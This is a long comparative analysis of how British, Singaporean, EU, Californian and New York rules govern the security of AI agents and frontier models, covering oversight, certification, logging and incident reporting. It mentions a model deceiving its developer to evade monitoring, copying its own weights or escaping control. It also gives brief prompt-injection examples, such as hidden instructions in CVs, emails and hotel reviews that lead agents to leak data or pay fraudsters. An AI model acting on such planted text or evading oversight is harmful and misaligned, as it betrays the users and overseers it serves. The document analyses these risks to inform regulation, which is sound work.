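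ETSI has mapped its standard to Singapore's AI security guidelines, so a firm that has worked through one can reuse much of its evidence for the other. No regulator in Britain or Singapore will fine a firm merely for ignoring these documents, but firms can still be fined under other laws. If an AI agent leaks personal data, Singapore's privacy regulator can impose a fine of up to S$1 million, or 10% of local turnover for larger firms, and Britain's can impose up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

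### When a person has to approve

The British and Singaporean texts differ on human approval. Suppose an AI assistant is about to pay £40,000 into a new account because an email said a supplier had changed banks.

The British code recommends that the firm build in the capability for human oversight, but it does not list any actions that need approval. It requires the firm to design, verify and maintain the technical measures that make oversight work only if the firm has chosen oversight as a way to control a risk. A firm that relies on a payment limit instead could let the £40,000 payment go through without asking anyone and still conform to the code.

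IMDA is more specific about when to stop the agent. It recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments. It also recommends approval when an agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database unrelated to its job, and lets users set their own limits. The payment to the new account would therefore wait for a person to approve it. IMDA also recognises that people tire of approving requests and come to trust the agent too much. It advises firms to make each request quick to understand, train the people who approve requests, and audit whether their oversight works.

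Singapore's text is more useful for designing an agent. Britain's is easier to check because an auditor can go through its numbered requirements, whereas Singapore's IMDA lets each firm decide what counts as high-stakes. Neither text ensures that a person approving a payment will phone the supplier first.

In their Australian-led guidance on agents, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance recommend that a person approve high-impact actions and that the system's designers, rather than the agent, decide which actions those are. Otherwise an attacker who hijacks the agent could make it treat a payment as routine and skip approval. The agencies group the risks into five categories: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread through connected systems, and unclear accountability. They advise firms to assume, until standards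 mature, that an agent may misbehave, and to put containment and the ability to undo its actions ahead of efficiency.

Unlike either national text, this guidance is signed by security agencies in five countries, so it gives a multinational firm the same advice in each. But it has no scheme for claiming conformity and no common channel for reporting incidents. If a London firm's agent damages a Sydney firm's system, the guidance helps both firms judge whether the agent had too much access, but it does not require the London firm to tell anyone in Australia.

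### What an ISO certificate covers

Firms that want an outside body to certify their practices often use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It covers an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. Certification is voluntary, and the firm pays the auditor.

The audit usually has two stages. First the auditor reads the firm's AI policy, its risk assessments, its assessments of how systems affect people, and a statement of which of the standard's 38 listed controls it uses and why it leaves out the rest. Then the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether the firm follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year in between.

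An auditor of the office assistant would check whether the firm had assessed the risk of prompt injection, put someone in charge of it, run the tests it planned and dealt with the results. The auditor would not have to send the assistant a hostile email. The firm could still pass if 8% of attacks succeeded in its own tests and a manager with the proper authority accepted that risk in writing, because the standard sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

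Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and Google holds one for its cloud services. In the Gray Swan hijacking contest, attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a difference that a buyer could not have guessed from the certificates. The comparison is loose, because the contest tested models in scenarios that the organizers had built, while each certificate covers particular services.

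A certificate shows that somebody is responsible for the system and that the firm keeps records, both of which help investigators after an incident. A buyer who wants evidence about the agent itself needs attack tests on the version it will use, with the buyer's own tools and permissions. ETSI's companion specification, TS 104 216, comes closer to evaluating the product because it covers assessing systems against EN 304 223. But the British provisions on testing don't specify how hard the testers should try or what result is good enough, so a firm can meet them with an easy test.

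### Do firms do what voluntary documents recommend?

No published study has scored a large sample of firms against the British code or Singapore's framework. The nearest evidence on agents is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, in which Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and tools for business workflows. They searched public documents for 45 pieces of information about each agent and gave the developers a chance to correct the entries.

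The AI Agent Index found no published internal safety test results for 25 of its 30 agents, and no information about external testing for 23. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the underlying model. An earlier edition, from 2025, covered 67 agents and found a formal safety policy for about 19% and external safety evaluations for fewer than 10%. The two editions chose their agents differently, so the numbers do not show a trend.

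The index measures what companies disclose, so it is poor evidence of what they do in private. A company could test its agent thoroughly, publish nothing and still comply with the British code, which requires developers to test but only recommends that they share the findings, and only with operators. But customers and victims have to rely on what companies reveal, and for most of these agents they would have learned very little.

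In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 leading companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. They broke the commitments down into a detailed rubric and searched for public evidence that each company had kept them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

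This method is hard to apply to security, because a careful company has reasons not to describe its defences. A company that scores zero may have kept quiet about its security rather than neglected it. Even so, some companies disclosed something about their security without giving away secrets, and an outsider cannot tell a silent company with good defences from one with none.

Other commitments required companies to publish a document, which makes compliance easier to check. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, which Britain hosted with South Korea, 16 companies agreed to publish policies on severe AI risks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. By December 2025, the evaluation group METR counted 12 of the 20 that had published one. Most signatories therefore kept this simple promise, some of them late, and the eight with no policy on METR's list faced no penalty.

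The evidence suggests that voluntary commitments change behaviour, but unevenly, and least where outsiders cannot see the result. Most of this evidence comes from large AI developers, which have reputations to protect and staff to write policies. An ordinary company that buys an agent to handle invoices has less reason to read a code of practice, and nobody has measured how many such companies do.

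### From code to law

Supporters of voluntary codes reply that adoption takes time and that a code can prepare the way for a law. Britain has a good precedent in the voluntary code for internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, that the government published in October 2018. That code too had 13 guidelines and went to ETSI, which issued a specification in 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. Parliament then made three of the guidelines compulsory. Since April 2024, manufacturers selling in Britain have had to avoid universal default passwords, publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will supply updates. Those that fail to comply risk fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue.

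While the IoT code was voluntary, most manufacturers did not follow even its cheap and simple guideline to publish a way to report flaws. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, checked more than 300 device makers each year and found that about 10% had done so in 2018, when the code appeared, and about 27% in 2022. Part of that rise may have come from the expectation of a law, which the government had announced in 2020. The code did give legislators wording that engineers had already tried out. If the AI code took as long to become enforceable law, its first compulsory provisions would arrive in the middle of 2030.

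The British government is already moving faster because of AI agents. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their systems. Narayan (2026) explained in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that ministers were considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, so that organisations would identify and report near misses and learn from AI incidents. The government was also starting to plan its response to agents that cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that the changes to the bill would cover loss of control, where an AI system evades human oversight.

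A week later the government tabled an amendment intended to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow, so firms do not yet know exactly what they would have to report. The Bill mainly covers essential services, such as hospitals and energy suppliers, and some of the companies that supply them. A small firm with an AI office assistant would probably not be covered and would have only the voluntary code to follow.

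The amendment also deals with incident reporting. The code requires firms to have an incident plan but not to report incidents to the authorities, so legislators cannot simply copy its wording, as they did for connected devices. They can still use its requirement to keep logs, without which a firm would have little to report.

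## The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union already requires companies to report certain AI incidents, while Britain is still drafting its rules. The two EU laws that matter most for agents are the AI Act, which covers AI systems and the general-purpose models they run on, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of hardware and software products. Neither has separate rules for agents, so an agent's legal position depends on its purpose, the model inside it and how a company sells it.

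### Two agents under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's security duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of how it is used. The National Law Review notes that the uses listed in Annex III of the Act include employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. "Provider" is the Act's term for the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. An agent's provider is usually the firm that sells the finished product, whether or not it trained the model.

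An agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and invites the best to interview is clearly high-risk, because Annex III lists systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. A provider can sometimes avoid the high-risk category by showing that its system does only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people, as this agent does when it ranks candidates. The provider must therefore secure the agent, equip it to keep logs, assess its conformity and report serious incidents. The employer is the deployer and, according to the European Commission's summary of *Article 26*, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs and inform candidates that the system helps make decisions about them.

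The AI Act does not list travel booking as a high-risk use, so its high-risk rules on cybersecurity, logging and incident reports do not apply to an agent that books travel, even if it holds a customer's passport number and spends thousands of euros on a credit card. The agent's provider must still make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. The firms that sell and use the agent must also support their staff in learning about AI, though they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

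The same attack could work on both agents. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV to forward the other CVs to an outside address, and a hotel review could contain an instruction to send a guest's passport details to a stranger. The Act requires only the recruitment vendor to prepare for this. Sorting systems by use makes sense for unfair decisions, since losing a job matters more than getting a poor hotel, but it is a much worse guide to security because the harm a hijacked agent can do depends on what it can access. For example, an office assistant that can read a manager's inbox and pay invoices is not high-risk under the Act either.

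The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026, giving even the recruitment vendor more time to prepare. It moved the start of the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A second set of duties depends on the model and applies now. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can designate other models using criteria such as the number of users and access to tools. The developer of such a model has duties whatever its customers do with it. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these duties still apply when the developer builds the model into its own product. If the travel agent runs on one of these models,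 the law therefore requires security measures for the model but not for the agent around it.

### Article 15 and the logging rules

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit weaknesses and alter their use, outputs or performance. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* lists attacks that include tampering with training data or ready-made components, feeding a model inputs designed to cause mistakes, and extracting confidential information.

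Prompt injection is not on the list, though a hidden instruction arguably counts as an input designed to cause a mistake. Memory poisoning fits less well, because the attacker plants a false record after training has ended. The general duty to resist outsiders should cover both, so the omission is probably not a legal loophole. But the article gives engineers little guidance on how much protection is enough. *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, says the strength of a system's protections and the thoroughness of its testing must be judged in context. Given the results of Gray Swan's contest, "appropriate" cannot mean immune, but nobody has yet settled what rate of successful attacks would be acceptable.

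Most of Article 15 also concerns attacks on the system itself. If the recruitment agent breaks into a university's records to check a degree, with no attacker involved, the provider's general duty to manage foreseeable risks is more relevant.

Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, in enough detail to reveal risks and let the provider monitor the system after sale, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 12*. Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers.

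Article 12 gives a minimum list of log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), which drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain, points out that the logging rules prescribe no fields for tool calls, writing to memory or passing work to another agent. A recruitment vendor might record the time and score of every ranking but leave out the web page that the agent read just before it changed a candidate's score.

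Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. Pustozerova and colleagues worry about attacks that build up gradually. If someone plants a false record in an agent's memory in January and the agent first acts on it in August, the log from January may no longer exist.

The duty to keep logs covers only logs under a firm's control, and the company that hosts the recruitment agent's model may hold others. Article 25 partly deals with this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models and tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Omnibus made a breach of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The Act therefore partly covers the makers of tools for high-risk agents, unless they offer the tools to the public under a free and open-source licence.

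### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models and their physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The text published on artificialintelligenceact.eu does not define an adequate level of protection or set a reporting deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, specifies both for developers that choose to sign it.

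A signatory must set a "security goal" that states which attackers its defences should stop. These attackers must include outsiders who do not work for a state, as well as insiders, and the signatory must consider its models' current and expected capabilities. The Code's measures for meeting the goal include encrypting the model's weights, keeping a register of the devices that hold them, restricting who can access the weights and having independent reviewers test the defences. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

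The Code treats the model as a possible insider that might copy its own weights or sabotage the company's work, so it calls for sandboxes around models. Its security chapter is mainly about preventing models from being stolen or escaping, and it offers little help to a deployer whose AI office assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email. The Code does mention tools that identify agents and monitor incidents, as examples of safety measures that signatories may choose.

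Signatories also accept more scrutiny than voluntary codes usually require. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), each signatory must write a risk framework and review it at least once a year. It must send the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days of confirming it. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model and its step-by-step reasoning.

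Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, but the Omnibus confirms that following a code does not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission can therefore examine a signatory's compliance without first rebutting such a presumption. If it finds a breach, it takes the signatory's commitments under the Code into account when setting the fine.

### Reporting serious incidents

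Article 73 applies to incidents involving high-risk systems. The definition, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance, covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

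The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's text of *Article 73* also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The Code has its own limits for developers of systemic-risk models:

| Harm | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of Practice: systemic-risk models |
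|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The second row matters most for agents. Under the Code, a signatory has to report a serious intrusion that its model carried out even if nobody was hurt and nothing was destroyed. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk agent has to report an intrusion only if it can be connected to one of the listed harms. After the initial report, a signatory to the Code updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025,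 according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, which bears on the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

If a hidden instruction in a CV makes a recruitment agent send other applicants' files to a stranger, the agent's vendor probably has to report an infringement of fundamental rights, because the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right. If the instruction only moves a dishonest applicant to the top of the list, an honest candidate loses an interview, but it would be hard to call that a serious incident. The same trick might work on 500 employers without any of them having to report it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty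 AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites a comparison of EU and Californian law that found no way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report, and no duty to report near misses.

After a report, the provider must investigate and correct the problem, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. The provider must tell the authority before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This is awkward with a poisoned agent, because engineers will want to erase its memory at once. A careful provider would disconnect the agent, save a copy of the memory and notify the authority before erasing anything.

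An employer that discovers a serious incident must first tell the vendor. If the employer can't reach the vendor, Article 73 applies to the employer instead, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. This rule is useful for agents because a small vendor may have closed by the time its agent causes such an incident.

It is unclear whether anyone has to report under Article 73 today. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the article has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. A vendor could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until December 2027. The Act also required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft for consultation until 26 September, according to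 the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

### How standards supply the detail

EU product law usually relies on harmonised standards to define terms like "appropriate". The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request. In May 2023 it asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including cybersecurity and record-keeping, by the end of April 2025. Their joint committee drafts a text, and national standards bodies comment on it and decide whether to approve it. The Commission then compares the approved standard with its request and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity applies only once the standard has been cited there.

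Suppose a cited standard required the recruitment vendor to run a fixed set of hijacking attempts against every new version of its agent. A vendor that followed the standard could show an inspector its test records, and the inspector would have to presume that the agent met the part of Article 15 that the standard covers. The authority could still produce evidence that the agent was insecure. A vendor that chose its own tests would have to persuade the inspector that they were good enough. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private bodies write them.

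Standards can also determine who assesses a product. The provider of a recruitment agent assesses its own product whether or not it applies standards. Under some product laws, however, a manufacturer can avoid paying for an outside assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards. To avoid one for a product that contains high-risk AI, it must also have applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's own specifications, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems.

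The committee missed the deadline in the request. White reports that some European organisations said they could not comply effectively without the promised standards. The law allowed them to prove conformity in other ways, but a small vendor would have had to guess what an inspector would accept and might have had to redo the work when the standard appeared.

Legislators accepted the complaint, and the Omnibus also attributes the postponement to the slow appointment of national authorities. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties once it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, or at a final deadline at the latest. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready, unless legislators postpone them again.

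The fixed dates remove an incentive for the committee to work slowly. Companies supply most of its members, and under the Commission's proposal, delays by the committee would have kept postponing those companies' duties. The delay so far may not have been deliberate, since the committee had to cover ten subjects in a field that kept changing.

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Agents may not stay exempt for long, since a vendor could lose the exemption by giving its recruitment agent a new model, or new tools that change how it reaches decisions. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

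### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", which include phones, routers and software. Its duties fall mainly on the manufacturer. It applies whatever the product is for, so it covers some agents that the AI Act's high-risk rules do not. An AI travel agent sold as a phone app is covered, along with the remote service that makes the app work. An agent that customers use only through a website is generally not covered, and many AI recruitment agents are sold that way.

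Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report security problems since 11 September 2026, according to SpringLex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application*. The duty covers products that were already on the market. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the fuller notification. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users.

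A successful prompt injection can be a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act. Pustozerova and colleagues list several flaws in agent products, including Microsoft's Copilot tools, that have identifiers in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. If a prompt injection in a hotel review hijacks a travel app, the app's manufacturer may have only 24 hours to send a first warning, even though the AI Act does not require the provider to report the hijacking. If the app breaks into an airline's booking system without any attacker behind it, it is less clear whether the manufacturer must report it. Nobody has maliciously exploited the app, and the Cyber Resilience Act defines a severe incident in terms of the security of the product and its users, whereas the damage is at the airline.

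From December 2027, manufacturers must also ensure that the products they sell have no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Developers already know that their models are open to prompt injection, so a strict reading of this requirement would keep most agents off the market. However, the law ties the requirement to the manufacturer's own risk assessment, which allows some flexibility. Regulators will more likely ask whether the manufacturer limited what a hijacked agent could do.

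If a high-risk agent meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities must treat it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The Omnibus wrote this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find. The manufacturer must still show that the system is accurate and can cope with errors, which Article 15 also requires. The two sets of requirements begin on 2 and 11 December 2027, so a firm can reasonably prepare for both at once.

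The Cyber Resilience Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for breaches of its main duties, including the duty to report. The reporting duty applies before the article on penalties does, so for the first fifteen months of that duty, a manufacturer that fails to report faces no fine under the Act.

### Other laws with shorter deadlines

An incident involving an agent may also fall under three laws that apply whether or not AI is involved. NIS2 covers organisations in important sectors such as energy, transport and health. DORA covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. The GDPR covers anyone who handles personal data.

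| Law | What triggers a report | First deadline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | A significant incident | 24 hours after becoming aware | Fuller notification at 72 hours, and a final report one month later |
| DORA | A major incident in a financial firm's computer systems | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware | Second report within 72 hours of the first, and a final report within a month of the second |
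| GDPR | A personal-data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware | Notice to the people affected, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |

These deadlines run in hours, so authorities will often learn of a hijacked agent through one of these laws well before any report under the AI Act is due. To avoid some of the duplication, the AI Act limits Article 73 reporting to infringements of fundamental rights when the provider of an Annex III system has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) applies this limit to sectors under NIS2. A discriminatory loan decision would need a separate report under the AI Act, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The Commission has also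 proposed a single entry point for reports under several of these laws.

NIS2 and DORA mostly place the duty to report an incident on the organisation that suffers it. If an AI travel agent breaks into an airline's booking system, the airline may have to warn its national authority within a day, while the company that ran the agent may have no duty to tell anyone.

### The AI Office's powers

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine them. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model directly. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

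The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. For example, the AI Office supervises a travel or recruitment agent sold by the model's developer and receives any serious-incident reports that the Act requires, but a national authority takes on both tasks if a start-up builds the same agent on a model it has bought. National authorities still supervise some uses regardless of who developed the model, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

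For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to explain how its system works. It can also order a company to preserve data, which would stop the company from deleting an agent's logs after the six-month minimum. A company that resists can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. National authorities can ask the AI Office to look into a case, but it has four months to tell them whether it will, and by then two thirds of the minimum period for keeping logs may have passed.

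Fines for breaching the high-risk rules have the same ceiling of 3% or €15 million, but for small and medium-sized firms and those slightly larger, the lower figure applies. The Act's list of duties that carry this ceiling omits Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, so the penalty for a late report by a provider under national supervision depends largely on national law. The Omnibus lets the AI Office apply the ceiling to a breach of any provision, so a model developer could be fined far more for the same late report.

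The Omnibus also instructs the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but it doesn't guarantee funding because those resources are subject to the normal budget procedure.

### Was the Act written for agents?

Critics say the AI Act's drafters had in mind a product that a provider tests, sells and then monitors while it does roughly the same thing each time. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that agents differ from such products because they combine tools, data and other agents while they work, so the conditions that lead to an incident may never have existed during testing. An agent's mistake may also develop over many steps, so a report on a single input and output would miss most of what happened.

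The AI Act's defenders can reasonably argue that it covers agents. It defines AI systems to include those with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs affect "physical or virtual environments", which describes an agent quite well. Pustozerova and colleagues themselves treat agents as a kind of AI system. The Commission can consider a model's access to tools when it decides whether the model poses systemic risk. Standards and guidelines can add log fields for tool calls or tests for prompt injection without a new law. General wording such as Article 15's is also less likely to become outdated than a list of attacks from 2024.

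Legislators could have done more in the Omnibus, but they used the phrase "Agentic AI" only once, as an example in a catch-all category of emerging technologies. The category belongs to a list of codes describing which technologies an outside assessor is competent to check. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor, so most agents will never be checked by one.

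The reply is weaker on classification, because neither a standard nor a guideline can make an AI travel agent or office assistant high-risk. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the areas already listed there, and general office work is not one of them. For these agents, the AI Act's security rules will continue to apply only to the model, and the Cyber Resilience Act and the GDPR will have to cover the rest.

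Another objection is that the EU cannot make foreign developers take its rules seriously. Schwab and colleagues describe the analyst Anton Leicht's view that repeated delays have undermined the Act and that enforcement against the leading developers is politically fragile. A related argument is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe. This seems right for much of the Act, since logs and conformity documents can vary by market. It is less convincing for the Code of Practice, because a developer cannot easily protect a model's weights only in Europe.

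Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22% of the provisions they found on general-purpose AI were in binding law, and only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

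## California's and New York's frontier AI laws

The United States has no federal statute on the security of advanced AI models, and NIST's guidance on agents is voluntary, so the American laws most like the EU's come from the states. The first was the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a third law of the same type, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. These laws apply to companies that train "frontier" models, the industry's term for the most advanced ones.

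### Which companies and risks SB 53 covers

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties fall on large developers.

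SB 53 is mainly about "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The last two are things an agent might do, although the law never mentions AI agents. The law also covers models that a company uses only in-house.

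### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including tests for dangerous capabilities, assessment by outsiders, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

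Every frontier developer must also publish a short report when it releases a new model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months.

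Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

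The developer must report the incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report to Cal OES needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, so the developer doesn't have to send logs or identify the victims. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can submit these reports.

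SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. If the employee proves in court that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

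The whistleblower protections in California's frontier AI law cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An accountant who learns that the company has skipped its security checks would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

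The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's ceiling of 3% would be $300 million. SB 53's penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

### New York's version

According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the original allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, cut those maximums to $1 million and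 $3 million and adopted California's thresholds and its four kinds of incident almost word for word.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
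| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement at least every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | For some employees | None in the Act itself |

New York's deadline is shorter than California's and can start earlier. The 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if its investigators aren't yet certain.

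New York also makes large developers share the costs of the new office that supervises them. The office can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement, which names its main owners and three contacts. It can also write further rules, including on what developers must disclose after an incident. This power may matter more than the registration, because New York could require better incident reports without a new statute. The Act gives victims no right to sue under it.

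### How a company's own promise becomes binding

Both laws combine voluntary standards with binding law. Each lets a company choose its own rules, without setting a required level of security, but requires it to publish those rules in a framework and follow them. The framework must explain the company's approach to incorporating national and international standards, but the company decides which ones to use.

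Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that two people from different teams will approve every copy of an unreleased model's weights, and that it will apply the access controls in SP 800-53, NIST's security catalogue. California's SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it protects those weights, but doesn't require either measure. Once both are in the framework, however, the developer has to follow them, and California can penalize it if it doesn't. In Ohio, by contrast, a company can use its compliance with NIST's catalogue as a defence in some lawsuits.

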